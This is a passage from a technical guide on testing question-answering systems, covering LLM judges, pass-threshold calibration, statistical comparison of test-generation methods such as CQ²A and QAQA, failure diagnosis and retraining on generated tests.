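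Rewording the judge's instructions reduces this problem but does not remove it. On one dataset, more direct instructions cut GPT-4o's loss of accuracy from 37.3 to 22.5 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss slightly, to 40.3 points, but helped when the false answers were plausible.

In ordinary grading, the effect of the prompt depends on the judge. Ho and colleagues conclude that wording has little effect, which is roughly true of their strongest judge. But removing the worked examples from the prompt raised Mistral 7B's correlation with human judgments from 0.65 to 0.80. Removing the passage raised Qwen's from 0.85 to 0.91, perhaps because comparing two short answers rarely requires it. That result is a reason not to give CQ²A's judge the passage every time. A tester could leave it out at first and add it only when the two answers might be different names for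 the same thing.

### Answers that need their own rules

A program can check the answer to a yes/no question, such as "Did the city close the bridge to lorries?", without a similarity score. It looks for "yes" or "no" at the start of the reply and compares it with the expected answer. If the reply starts with neither, as in "It did, in 1964", the program can pass it to a judge.

For numbers and dates, a program should extract the value and compare it directly. This treats "33", "33 years" and "thirty-three" as equal but keeps 1931 and 1964 apart. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, compared such rules with a GPT-5 judge on whole-number answers. The rules extracted an answer from only 74.1% of the replies, but on those the two methods agreed 99.3% of the time. It makes sense to apply the rules first and use a judge for the replies where they find no answer.

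Measurements may need some tolerance. The judge's instructions in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) allow for rounding, so that 6.69 matches 6.7. The same tolerance makes no sense for years, since 1932 is wrong if the bridge opened in 1931.

For unanswerable questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues score declining to answer as 1 and anything else as 0, under both exact match and F1. The scoring program must count both "unknown" and "The passage does not say" as declining. The tester should also decide in advance how to treat mixed replies such as "The passage does not say, but probably Ada Lindqvist". *MUDDLE*'s judge marks every refusal as wrong, which works only if every question has an answer.

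If a question has several acceptable answers, the program can compare the reply with each one and keep the best score. If the answer is a list, the program should score each item separately. For example, if the question is "Which years does the passage mention?" and the system gives 1931 and 1964 but omits 1928, its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8. *ListQA* (2026) uses a model to judge whether each item is correct, then calculates F1. The model's judgments matched those of human graders on 92.8% of items.

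A simple way to recognize a right answer within a longer reply is to check whether the reply contains the expected answer. *Judging the Judges* (2024) tried this on 400 trivia questions. On a scale similar to kappa, agreement with people was 0.47 for exact match, 0.64 for the "contains" rule and 0.88 for the best model judges. The rule wrongly accepts replies such as "It was either Ada Lindqvist or the city", which includes the expected answer but leaves the choice open. Asking the system for a short answer avoids some of these cases, provided the real product would receive the same instruction.

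### Setting a threshold

*Tiny QA Benchmark++* (2025) recommends calibrating the pass threshold against human verdicts instead of adopting a standard figure. A tester can do this with a few hundred answers:

1. Run the system and sample about 400 answers, including some that the oracle accepted and some that it rejected. Check that the sample covers names, phrases and any other type of answer that will go through the similarity check.
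2. Have two people label each answer as right or wrong from the passage, without seeing its score. A third person can settle disagreements, as in *AMA-Bench* (2026), which validated a judge on 300 answers. Set aside any test whose question or expected answer is faulty.
3. Split the sample in half at random. On the first half, count the false alarms and missed failures at each possible threshold.
4. Decide how many false alarms one missed failure is worth, and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost.
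5. Apply that threshold to the second half and report the error rates found there.

The accepted answers in the first step are essential. Checking samples of reported failures, as Liu and colleagues did, can show how many were false alarms but not how many failures the oracle missed.

Suppose that the first half contains 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones. With these assumed counts, the best threshold depends on the cost of a missed failure:

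| Threshold | False alarms | Failures missed | Cost if both count equally | Cost if a missed failure counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 | 20 | 26 | 66 |
| 0.70 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 9 | 29 | 47 |
| 0.80 | 33 | 7 | 40 | 54 |
| 0.90 | 70 | 3 | 73 | 79 |

If both errors count equally, 0.70 is best. If a missed failure counts three times as much, 0.75 is slightly better, but the one-point difference is too small to rely on. Nine missed failures out of 50 is 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 31%.

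A random sample may contain too few wrong answers to be useful. If a system is wrong only 2% of the time, 200 answers will include about four mistakes. The tester can include more low-scoring answers, but must then weight the counts to reflect the full set of results. Otherwise, the sample will make false alarms look more common, relative to missed failures, than they are.

For a two-stage oracle, the tester should count errors after both stages, because the judge can still accept a right answer that falls below the threshold. The best threshold is therefore usually higher than it would be for similarity alone. A higher threshold sends more pairs to the judge, which costs more but gives the judge a chance to catch wrong answers such as "opened in 1964". The tester should recalibrate after changing the embedding model, the judge or its prompt, or after moving to a system that phrases its answers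 differently.

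## Counting failures and comparing methods across datasets

The simplest way to compare testing methods is to count the failures that each one reports. Liu and colleagues did this for CQ²A and two rivals: QAQA, which inserts redundant sentences, and QAAskeR+, which asks further questions about the system's own answers. All three methods started from the same datasets and tested UnifiedQA-v2-large. Two researchers then checked 100 reported failures for each method on each dataset, treating CQ²A's entity and relation questions as separate methods. The share they accepted is the precision of the reported failures. Multiplying it by the number of reports gives an estimate of the real failures:

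| Dataset | Method | Reported failures | Precision | Estimated real failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | CQ²A-Entity | 17,414 | 94% | 16,369 | 15,560–17,180 |
| BoolQ | CQ²A-Relation | 6,699 | 86% | 5,761 | 5,310–6,220 |
| BoolQ | QAQA | 2,423 | 62% | 1,502 | 1,270–1,730 |
| BoolQ | QAAskeR+ | 1,760 | 34% | 598 | 430–760 |
| SQuAD2 | CQ²A-Entity | 4,878 | 81% | 3,951 | 3,580–4,330 |
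| SQuAD2 | CQ²A-Relation | 2,589 | 74% | 1,916 | 1,690–2,140 |
| SQuAD2 | QAQA | 12,829 | 23% | 2,951 | 1,890–4,010 |
| SQuAD2 | QAAskeR+ | 4,390 | 73% | 3,205 | 2,820–3,590 |
| NarrativeQA | CQ²A-Entity | 2,512 | 82% | 2,060 | 1,870–2,250 |
| NarrativeQA | CQ²A-Relation | 2,827 | 82% | 2,318 | 2,110–2,530 |
| NarrativeQA | QAQA | 1,985 | 29% | 576 | 400–750 |
| NarrativeQA | QAAskeR+ | 2,746 | 74% | 2,032 | 1,800–2,270 |

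The paper does not give the intervals, which follow from the sample size. It weights each dataset equally when averaging precision, which gives 83% for CQ²A, 60% for QAAskeR+ and 38% for QAQA. Someone who read every QAQA report would find only about 29% of them real, because three quarters of the reports come from SQuAD2, where QAQA's precision was lowest.

### Differences between the datasets

CQ²A reported by far the most failures on BoolQ, perhaps partly because UnifiedQA-v2 was trained to answer yes/no questions about BoolQ passages, while CQ²A generates "who" and "what" questions about them. If the model answered "yes" to "Who designed the Marrow Bridge?", it would be plainly wrong. Such errors would also help explain why the checkers accepted 94% of the entity failures. QAQA's precision was highest on BoolQ too, probably because a change from "yes" to "no" can't be just a difference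 in phrasing.

On SQuAD2, CQ²A reported fewer failures than QAQA. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's many unanswerable questions, which they describe as having little corresponding context. But crowdworkers wrote each of those questions about a full paragraph, so there is plenty of text even though, as Shao and colleagues note, the paragraph lacks the answer. CQ²A also ignores the existing questions, so unanswerable ones don't reduce the number of facts it can extract.

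The number of passages better explains where each method found the most failures. BoolQ's development portion has 3,270 questions, most of them with their own passage. SQuAD2's has 11,873 questions but only about 1,200 paragraphs, and NarrativeQA's 3,461 questions cover only 115 stories. A method that starts from questions therefore has the most to work with in SQuAD2, while one that starts from passages has the most in BoolQ. Of the three datasets, CQ²A reported the most failures on BoolQ, and both of its rivals reported the most on SQuAD2.

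The unanswerable questions probably affected QAQA more than CQ²A. Suppose a system correctly declines to answer "Who designed the ferry landing?", then replies "Ada Lindqvist" after QAQA inserts a sentence. This is a real mistake, but Liu and colleagues accepted a failure only if the passage contained the expected answer, so their checkers would have to reject it. About half of SQuAD2's development questions are unanswerable, so this rule alone could account for many of QAQA's false alarms on that dataset.

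### Sampling error

Let *N* be the number of reported failures and *p* the share of the 100 checked cases that were real. The estimated number of real failures is *Np*, with an approximate 95% interval of

*N*(*p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/100))

For CQ²A-Entity on SQuAD2, the margin of error on the 81% is 7.7 percentage points, which gives 3,580 to 4,330 real failures. The interval for QAAskeR+ is 2,820 to 3,590. The intervals overlap slightly, but CQ²A-Entity probably found more real failures, because the estimated difference is 746, with a 95% interval of about 210 to 1,280.

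On NarrativeQA, the estimates of 2,060 and 2,032 are too close to rank, because the interval for their difference of 28 runs from about −275 to 330. Liu and colleagues state that CQ²A reported more failures than QAAskeR+ on all three datasets. On NarrativeQA, this is true only of CQ²A's relation questions, which produced 2,827 failures compared with QAAskeR+'s 2,746. Its entity questions produced fewer, at 2,512.

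The least certain estimate is QAQA's on SQuAD2, where each checked case represents 128 reports. CQ²A-Entity's estimate is 1,000 higher, but the interval for that difference runs from about −120 to 2,120. The entity questions alone therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that CQ²A found substantially more real failures than QAQA on this dataset. With the relation questions included, CQ²A's estimate is 5,867 and QAQA's is 2,951, a difference too large to be explained by sampling error.

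Checking 100 cases for every method and dataset is an inefficient use of the checkers' time. QAQA's estimate on SQuAD2 would need about 770 checks to have the same margin of error, in number of failures, as the QAAskeR+ estimate on that dataset. QAAskeR+ on BoolQ, which has only 1,760 reports, would need fewer than 20. A tester who wants accurate totals should check more cases where there are more reports, while one who wants to compare precision should check a similar number for every method and dataset.

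These intervals are also valid only if the checkers' verdicts are correct. The two researchers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 before discussing their disagreements. After discussion, they accepted about two thirds of the cases on average. If each had accepted that share beforehand, they would have disagreed on about 11% of the 1,200 cases, or some 130. They settled on one verdict for each case, but another pair of checkers might have decided some of them differently. Changing five verdicts in QAQA's SQuAD2 sample would move its estimate by about 640 failures.

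### Tests run and distinct facts

A number of failures means little without the number of tests, which Liu and colleagues do not report. They report 17,414 failures on entity tests for BoolQ, which would be a failure rate of 87% if CQ²A ran 20,000 of these tests but 9% if it ran 200,000.

The paper does give failure rates for a smaller UnifiedQA model, which it used in a retraining experiment. Before retraining, that model failed 42.8% of a sample of CQ²A's tests on BoolQ, 34.4% on SQuAD2 and 50.7% on NarrativeQA. NarrativeQA therefore had the highest failure rate here, although it had the fewest CQ²A failures in the main comparison. If the large model had failed at the same rates, its reported failures would imply about 56,000 tests on BoolQ, 22,000 on SQuAD2 and 10,500 on NarrativeQA. The large model probably failed less often, so the actual numbers of tests may be higher. Even so, CQ²A's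 high failure count on BoolQ could be mostly due to the number of tests.

The methods may also have run very different numbers of tests on the same dataset. QAQA reported 12,829 failures on SQuAD2, more than the 11,873 original questions, so it must have altered some questions more than once.

Shen, Li and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared QALT with QAQA and QAAskeR. Each method could make only one new test from each original question, and the researchers divided the reported failures by the number of attempts:

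| System | Method | BoolQ | SQuAD2 | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | QALT | 20.9% | 25.9% | 23.1% |
| ChatGPT | QAQA | 20.6% | 12.8% | 9.9% |
| ChatGPT | QAAskeR | 0.6% | 21.1% | 8.2% |
| ChatGLM | QALT | 26.5% | 25.7% | 22.3% |
| ChatGLM | QAQA | 25.7% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| ChatGLM | QAAskeR | 2.0% | 18.5% | 8.1% |

The paper prints 21.6% for QAAskeR on SQuAD2 with ChatGPT, but its own counts, 2,506 failures from 11,873 questions, give 21.1%.

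These rates count every attempt, including those where the method could not produce a test. This makes them useful for judging a method, since one that can rarely make a test is of limited use, but misleading for judging a system. QAAskeR's 0.6% on BoolQ does not mean that ChatGPT passed 99.4% of the tests, because many attempts may not have produced a test. A report should therefore give both the number of attempts and the number of tests the system answered.

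Shen, Li and colleagues limited each question to one new test because several wrong answers may have the same cause, and nobody can yet sort a neural network's failures by cause. CQ²A makes this problem worse by requesting five questions for each entity and ten for each relation. If a system wrongly believes that the city designed the Marrow Bridge, it will probably fail all of these:

- Who designed the Marrow Bridge?
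- Which person was responsible for the Marrow Bridge's design?
- Who drew up the design of the bridge that opened in 1931?

If a system misread one fact and answered three questions about it incorrectly, that would count as three failures. Another system might misread both who designed the bridge and what destroyed the ferry landing, but face only one question about each. It would have two failures and look better, despite misreading twice as many facts.

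Repeated questions also make a failure rate look more precise than it is. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. With *m* questions about each fact, and a correlation of *ρ* between the results for two questions about the same fact,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Suppose a test set has five questions on each of 200 facts, and a system fails 200 of the 1,000 tests. If *ρ* is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 1,000 tests provide about as much information as 294 independent ones (1,000/3.4). The failure rate is 20%. Treating the tests as independent would give an interval of 17.5% to 22.5%, but the corrected interval is 15.4% to 24.6%.

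With ten questions for each of 100 facts, the design effect would be 6.4, and the interval would widen to between 13.7% and 26.3%. CQ²A's filters reduce the problem by removing questions, especially those about relations. On SQuAD2, they kept, on average, at most about three of the ten relation questions requested. The value of *ρ* here is invented, but a tester can estimate the real value from how often questions about the same fact fail together.

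This correction does not apply to the intervals in the main comparison. Those intervals estimate how many of a fixed set of reported failures were real, and a random sample of 100 is enough for that estimate even if many of the failures are about the same facts. The design effect matters when a tester uses the failure rate to predict how the system will do on other facts or passages.

Testers should count distinct facts as well as failures. They can first group questions that come from the same sentence and have the same expected answer, then merge groups that ask about the same thing. For example, questions based on the entity "Ada Lindqvist" and on the relation "designed" between Lindqvist and the bridge both test who designed the bridge. Adding CQ²A's entity and relation failures together therefore counts some facts twice.

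If a fact counts as failed whenever the system gets any question about it wrong, facts with more questions are more likely to count as failed. A system that answers each question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get at least one question wrong for 23% of facts with five questions and 40% of facts with ten. A fairer method is to calculate the failure rate for each fact and then average those rates, so that every fact has equal weight. The system may also get questions about several facts wrong because they come from the same hard passage. To allow for this, the tester can repeatedly resample whole passages with replacement and measure how much the average varies.

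Two methods with similar totals may still find different failures. *When Knowledge Changes* measures this with the Jaccard index, the number of failures found by both methods divided by the number found by at least one. It compared altering documents before a system split them into sections with altering them afterward. The index was between 12% and 45%, so using both methods found many failures that either one alone would have missed. CQ²A and QAQA write different questions, so comparing them this way would require counting the facts on which each found failures. If each found failures on 300 facts, and 100 of those facts were the same, the index would be 100/500, or 20%.

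The order of the tests matters too if the tester can't run them all. Shao and colleagues plotted the share of QAQA's reported failures found so far against the share of tests run, and used the area under the curve to compare different orders. If two of ten tests fail, running those two first gives an area of 0.9, and running them last gives 0.1. One of their orderings uses gradients to measure how strongly each word affects the model's output, and starts with the tests whose inserted sentences contain the most influential words from the original question. It found failures significantly faster than QAQA's own order. But the curve counts false alarms as failures, so a larger area does not necessarily mean that testers find real mistakes sooner.

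### The disagreement over QAQA

In 2022 QAQA's developers reported a precision of 97.67%, far above the 38% that Liu and colleagues later found. The QALT paper seems to support the higher figure. Its totals imply that 5,931 of QAQA's 6,097 reported failures were real, or about 97%. These are the precision figures from the two later papers:

| Paper | Method | BoolQ | SQuAD2 | NarrativeQA | Average |
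|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALT | QALT | 87% | 88% | 85% | 86.7% |
| QALT | QAQA | 98% | 97% | 98% | 97.7% |
| QALT | QAAskeR | 22% | 60% | 65% | 49.0% |
| CQ²A | QAQA | 62% | 23% | 29% | 38.0% |
| CQ²A | QAAskeR+ | 34% | 73% | 74% | 60.3% |

The QALT paper reports the same averages as the 2022 study, 97.67% for QAQA and 49% for QAAskeR. Shen, Li and colleagues say they took 100 tests for each method and dataset, but their experiment used ChatGPT and ChatGLM, while the 2022 study tested older software. Both averages are very unlikely to match to two decimal places by chance, so the later paper probably reused the earlier figures and should not count as independent confirmation.

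Rivalry between research groups can't explain the disagreement. Qingchao Shen and Junjie Chen co-wrote all three papers, and Shuang Liu co-wrote the QAQA and CQ²A papers, so some of the people who reported 97.67% for QAQA also reported 38%. The later paper's authors had an interest in showing that their new method is better, but they also had reason to understand QAQA well.

The labelling rules differ in ways that matter for QAQA:

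| Method studied | When a reported failure is real |
|---|---|
| CQ²A | The question is natural, coherent, clear and relevant; the passage contains the expected answer; and the system's answer has a different meaning |
| QALT | The checkers understand the question, can find the right answer from the passage, and judge that the system's answer differs in meaning from the expected one |
| QAQA | The checkers labelled false alarms and naturalness separately |

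The last entry comes from the code repository where Shen, Chen and colleagues published their labels. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, state that they count a failure on an unnatural or irrelevant question as a false alarm, even if the system's answer is wrong.

Suppose QAQA generates the question "I heard that the Corran Bridge replaced a ferry in 1954. Who designed the Marrow Bridge?" and the system misreads the passage and answers "the city". This counts as a real failure under the QALT paper's rule, because the question is understandable and has a clear answer. Under the CQ²A paper's rule, a checker who thought nobody would ask such a question would have to reject it.

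Another difference may arise when the original answer was the wrong one. Suppose the system first answered "the city" and then, after QAQA added the sentence, correctly answered "Ada Lindqvist". The two answers disagree, so QAQA has exposed a mistake, but a checker who compared only the new answer with the correct one would call it a false alarm. Checkers of QAAskeR's results on UnifiedQA accepted a violation if either answer was wrong, which seems the better rule for any method that compares two answers.

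The naturalness requirement probably explains much of QAQA's lower precision. Its precision fell sharply between the two papers, as one would expect if the new rule mainly penalised inserted sentences. The figures for QAAskeR and its successor differ much less between the papers, and in both papers they are lowest on BoolQ.

But naturalness can't easily explain why QAQA's precision was 62% on BoolQ and only 23% on SQuAD2 and 29% on NarrativeQA. GPT-4o rated QAQA's questions about equally unnatural on all three datasets, between 2.4 and 2.7 out of 5. Unanswerable questions may partly explain the lower precision on SQuAD2. On NarrativeQA, where answers are free-form, QAQA's similarity check may have counted correct answers as wrong because they were worded differently.

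The two studies also ran QAQA differently. The 2022 study reported 8,133 failures across the same three datasets, while Liu and colleagues reported 17,237. Liu and colleagues tested a newer version of UnifiedQA and must have made more than one test from some questions. The additional failures could include a larger share of false alarms, so the two precision figures may describe quite different sets of tests. Relabelling the 2022 sample under the later rule would help separate the effects. Since the repository has labels for both false alarms and naturalness, a researcher could start by counting how many of the accepted failures came from unnatural questions.

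A good argument for Liu and colleagues' definition is that developers have limited time, and a mistake on a question nobody asks may not be worth fixing. Shen, Li and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing QALT, that unnatural tests can reveal defects, but that these defects are usually less harmful because users rarely encounter them. A test suite meant to predict what users will experience needs natural questions.

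The broader definition of a real failure is more useful for finding out whether a system can read. Inserting an irrelevant sentence should not change a system's answer about who designed the Marrow Bridge. If it does, the system has a weakness that may also appear in ordinary use, since people sometimes write rambling questions. Checkers can also judge more objectively whether an answer is wrong than whether a question is natural. The QALT paper's checkers agreed with a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for the CQ²A paper's, although the two groups labelled different tests.

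Including naturalness in precision also counts it twice in the comparison. Liu and colleagues report separate naturalness ratings, on which CQ²A does best, and the same quality then raises CQ²A's precision relative to QAQA's. Including it can even reverse a ranking. With the QALT paper's precision figures, QAQA found an estimated 2,475 real failures in ChatGPT and QAAskeR found 1,693. Applying the CQ²A paper's figures to the same reports would give about 870 for QAQA and 2,050 for QAAskeR. This calculation is only an illustration, because the CQ²A paper tested a different system and used QAAskeR+ instead of QAAskeR.

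The best solution is for checkers to record separately whether the test is valid, whether the system's answer is wrong, and whether a user might plausibly ask the question. Readers can then calculate precision under either definition. It would also help to have some people judge the answers and others the wording, because QAQA's inserted sentences make its questions easy to recognise, and a checker may expect them to be bad.

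### What a comparison should report

For two methods to be comparable, their reports need to include the details below. The example extends the invented run of 1,000 tests, assuming that checkers accepted 85 of 100 reported failures:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | UnifiedQA-v2-large, with the exact input format and settings |
| Tests run | 1,000 tests answered, from 1,400 attempts |
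| Distinct facts | 200 facts from 40 passages, with five questions each |
| Reported failure rate | 20.0%, with a 95% interval of 15.4–24.6% after correcting for repeated facts |
| Labelling rule | A failure is real if the test is valid and the answer is wrong; naturalness has a separate label |
| Annotator agreement | Two people checked every case, with a kappa of 0.80 before discussion |
| Estimated real failure rate | 17%, with a 95% interval of about 13–21% |

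The estimated real failure rate is 17%, which is 20% multiplied by the precision of 85%. Its interval includes uncertainty in both figures, but doesn't account for real failures that the oracle missed.

Measuring agreement requires at least two independent verdicts on the same cases. *When Knowledge Changes* reports labels from two people on 100 pairs of original and altered tests, so agreement can be measured. Cho and colleagues instead divided the violations they checked among three authors. That let them cover more cases, but if each case had only one checker, nobody can tell how much the result depended on who checked it. A compromise is to have two people label a random subset and one person label the rest.

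When two methods use the same passages, the tester should compare their results passage by passage. A difficult passage is likely to raise both failure rates, and taking the difference within each passage removes much of that shared variation. Comparing two datasets is harder because both the passages and the types of question change. Using one method, with the same number of questions per fact, at least prevents a dataset from looking harder just because it has more tests.

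## Diagnosing failures and retraining the system

A developer who finds 200 failures can't fix them one by one, because retraining changes the whole neural network. So it helps to first find out what the failures have in common.

### Grouping the failures

Testers can start with properties that a program can check, such as the type of the expected answer, the question word, and which sentence of the passage contains the answer. They should sort the passed tests too, so that they can compare failure rates. The table does this for an invented run of 1,000 tests on 40 short local histories, one of which is the Marrow Bridge passage:

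| Expected answer | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or organisation | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Place or thing | 300 | 48 | 16% |
| Action | 200 | 32 | 16% |
| Year | 200 | 90 | 45% |

Year questions account for fewer than half of the failures, but their failure rate is nearly three times that of any other group. Splitting them by the number of years in the passage narrows the problem. Suppose the system fails 6 of 50 when the passage contains only one year, and 84 of 150 when it contains several. It can evidently recognise a year, but often chooses the wrong one. A tester who compares many groups will find some differences due to chance, so they need to check the pattern on new passages.

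Failure counts alone can mislead. Wang and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework*, sorted 100 wrong answers that the model ELECTRA-small gave to SQuAD questions after someone had added a distracting sentence to the passage. They attributed 61 to matching words, 25 to poor handling of numbers and 14 to confusing one entity with another. A reader can't tell from these counts which kind of question was hardest without also knowing how many of each kind the model answered. The categories also overlap. When asked what position Von Miller plays, the model answered "hamster", which the added sentence gave as Otto Baker's position. Wang and Lee counted this as confusing two entities, but the model could equally have been matching the words "position" and "play".

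Jia and Liang, who designed those distracting sentences, compared failures with successes in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). For one version of BiDAF, an early neural reading model, the question shared a four-word sequence with the original passage in 41.5% of successes but only 21.0% of failures. Across their four main models, the wrong answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of failures, which is strong evidence that the sentence caused them.

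A difference between groups may also come from how the tests were made. In Jia and Liang's experiment, questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the BiDAF model's successes and 11.8% of its failures, so short questions seemed easier. Shao and colleagues found the opposite with QAQA's tests on SQuAD2 and NarrativeQA, where short questions failed more often. Jia and Liang's program builds its distractor by changing words in the question, and when the question is short, changing one word leaves a distractor that bears little resemblance to it. QAQA adds a sentence from elsewhere, which can overwhelm a short question. Neither result shows that a system answers short questions better or worse in general.

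### A diagnosis on the Marrow Bridge passage

Suppose one of the failures is the question "In what year did a flood destroy the ferry landing?", to which the system answers 1931 instead of 1928. The tester runs it again several times, each time making one change to the original test:

| Change | System's answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| None, repeated five times | 1931 every time | The mistake is not random |
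| Question reworded as "When did the ferry landing suffer its destruction by flood?" | 1931 | The wording is probably not the cause |
| Full sentence requested | "A flood destroyed the ferry landing in 1931." | The answer format is probably not the cause |
| First sentence of the passage removed | 1928 | The first sentence misleads the system |
| "The port opened in 1890." added at the start | 1890 | The system seems to choose the first year in the passage |

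The system answers correctly on the shorter passage. It may have wrongly connected the flood with the opening of the bridge in the original, or it may choose the first year it finds, which is now 1928. The last change helps tell these explanations apart, because a system that had confused the two events would probably still answer 1931, while one that picks the first year would answer 1890.

The tester can then check the explanation against the other failures. If 70 of the 84 wrong answers in passages with several years were the first year mentioned, a tendency to pick the first year would explain most of them. The system may also have passed some tests this way. If the bridge's opening year came first in the passage, the system could correctly answer "In what year did the Marrow Bridge open?" while ignoring everything in the question except "what year".

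### Running the most promising tests first

Shao and colleagues tried two ways of ordering QAQA's tests of a UnifiedQA model so that likely failures come first. The gradient-based one, GRI, calculates a gradient for each word *x*ᵢ of the original question:

gradient of *x*ᵢ = ∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ

*L* is the model's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. A large gradient means a small change to the word's numerical representation would change the loss a lot. A test's score is the largest gradient among the top-ranked question words that also appear in the inserted sentence, or zero if none do.

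Suppose that in the question "Who designed the Marrow Bridge?", the word "designed" has a gradient of 0.8 and "Bridge" has a gradient of 0.5. A test that inserts "Tomas Reyer designed the Corran Bridge" would score 0.8, one that inserts "The Corran Bridge replaced a ferry in 1954" would score 0.5, and one that inserts a sentence about tennis would score zero. GRI would run the tests in that order.

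The second method, WALI, estimates how closely the inserted sentence is connected with the answer. Let *A* be a matrix of the model's attention weights, which link each word of the input to each word of the answer. Let *B* be a matrix from another language model, BERT, that aligns the input with the words of the inserted sentence. WALI multiplies them:

*C* = *B*ᵀ*A*

Each entry of *C* links a word of the inserted sentence to a word of the answer, and WALI starts with the tests with the largest entries.

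Shao and colleagues score an order of tests by the area under the curve of failures found. A random order scores about 50 out of 100, and the best possible order scores 100 minus half the percentage of tests that fail.

| Dataset | QAQA's order | GRI | Best possible | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 51.37 | 58.24 | 89.72 | 18% |
| NarrativeQA | 51.04 | 55.54 | 84.59 | 13% |
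| SQuAD2 | 50.19 | 52.68 | 80.86 | 8% |

The last column divides GRI's improvement by the improvement a perfect order would bring. GRI does only modestly well by that measure, but it can still save a lot of time early on. The first 1,000 BoolQ tests in GRI's order revealed 315 failures, compared with 221 in QAQA's order, and finding 200 failures took 522 tests instead of 890.

WALI did little better overall than QAQA's order. The paper gives no areas for WALI but reports a gain of about 5% on SQuAD2. If that is a relative gain, it equals GRI's there, so the evidence that GRI is better comes mainly from the other two datasets.

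GRI misses failures in which the inserted sentence shares no important words with the question. For example, a model correctly answered "Cynthia" when asked for another name for the goddess Diana, but answered "juliet is diana" after QAQA added a sentence about Pauline admiring Juliet's arrogance and beauty. Both methods also need access to the model's internals, which testers don't have when a company offers its model only through an online service.

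A tester who stops early needs a separate random sample to estimate the overall failure rate, because the tests run first may fail more often than the rest. On BoolQ, 31.5% of the first 1,000 tests in GRI's order failed, while the best possible score implies that about 21% of all the tests did.

People who review failures need a different order from GRI's, which may put several tests with the same important words next to each other. A reviewer learns little from reading five failures about who designed the bridge, so it makes more sense to read one failure per fact first, starting with the groups that have the highest failure rates.

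### Retraining on generated tests

Generated tests come with expected answers, so developers can also use them as training data. Liu and colleagues did this with UnifiedQA-v2-small. For each dataset, they removed duplicates and randomly selected 10,000 of CQ²A's test cases for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for measuring the error rate. Shen, Li and colleagues retrained ChatGLM-6B on 4,500 question-answer pairs from QALT, 1,500 for each dataset. They used LoRA, which requires less computation than full retraining because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

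| Tests and model | Dataset | Error before | Error after | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQ²A, UnifiedQA-v2-small | BoolQ | 42.8% | 16.8% | 26.0 | 61% |
| CQ²A, UnifiedQA-v2-small | SQuAD2 | 34.4% | 12.5% | 21.9 | 64% |
| CQ²A, UnifiedQA-v2-small | NarrativeQA | 50.7% | 17.5% | 33.2 | 65% |
| QALT, ChatGLM-6B | BoolQ | 17.64% | 12.17% | 5.5 | 31% |
| QALT, ChatGLM-6B | SQuAD2 | 24.31% | 16.07% | 8.2 | 34% |
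| QALT, ChatGLM-6B | NarrativeQA | 25.03% | 14.87% | 10.2 | 41% |

The average fall for CQ²A is 27.0 percentage points, or 63% in relative terms. The paper's text gives an average decrease of 30.2%, which matches neither figure.

For QALT, the average error rate fell from 22.33% to 14.37%. Shen, Li and colleagues also report that retraining repaired 29.32% of the defects. They define this figure as the fall in the error rate divided by the original rate, but that formula gives 35.6% for their averages. The 29.32% also can't be the share of original failures that the new model answers correctly, because that share can't be smaller than the net fall. The starting rate on BoolQ is also puzzling, because ChatGLM failed 26.5% of QALT's tests on that dataset in the main experiment, which supplied the tests for this one.

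Other methods have produced similar results. Shen, Chen and colleagues used QAQA's tests to cut UnifiedQA's violation rate from 44.29% to 20.51%. *Knowledge Graph Driven Inference Testing for Question Answering Software* reports that retraining models on KGIT's tests made them better at drawing inferences.

These falls are too large to be due to chance, but they don't necessarily mean the models read better. CQ²A's expected answers have a recognisable style, with phrases such as "opened in 1931" and single verbs such as "destroyed". UnifiedQA could reduce its reported failures by learning to answer in that style. Generated questions also tend to resemble one another. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025), a study of questions about products, found that synthetic questions were more alike than crowdworkers' questions and easier for a language model to predict.

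A further weakness of CQ²A's experiment is that its training and test cases may share passages. Liu and colleagues removed duplicates, but they describe selecting test cases at random, not separating them by passage. The training set could therefore contain "Who designed the Marrow Bridge?" and the test set "Which person was responsible for the Marrow Bridge's design?" If the NarrativeQA cases came from the development portion, 12,000 cases would share only 115 stories, more than 100 per story. The model also trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, which gave it ample opportunity to memorise answers. QALT's experiment avoided most of this problem by generating its training and test cases from different portions of the datasets, but both sets used the same three kinds of alteration, with stock openings such as "It is acknowledged that".

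### Testing whether the improvement carries over

Jia and Liang showed how completely a retrained model can depend on its generator's habits. They trained one copy of BiDAF on SQuAD alone and another on SQuAD plus questions with generated distractors. Then they made a slightly different generator, which used other fake names and put the distractor at the start of the passage instead of the end. These are the F1 scores:

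| Test questions | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractors from the usual generator | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractors from the altered generator | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The third row shows that the model had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid the usual fake answers, although the first two rows suggest a near-complete fix. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) proposes removing these cues by placing the distractor at random and using a wider range of fake answers. For CQ²A, a similar step would be to have several language models write the questions and to vary the form of the expected answers.

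Scores on the original benchmark can reveal other side effects. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, gave trained models a small number of examples from a difficult test set, then measured them on both that set and the original one. They distinguish three outcomes:

| Difficult tests | Original tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
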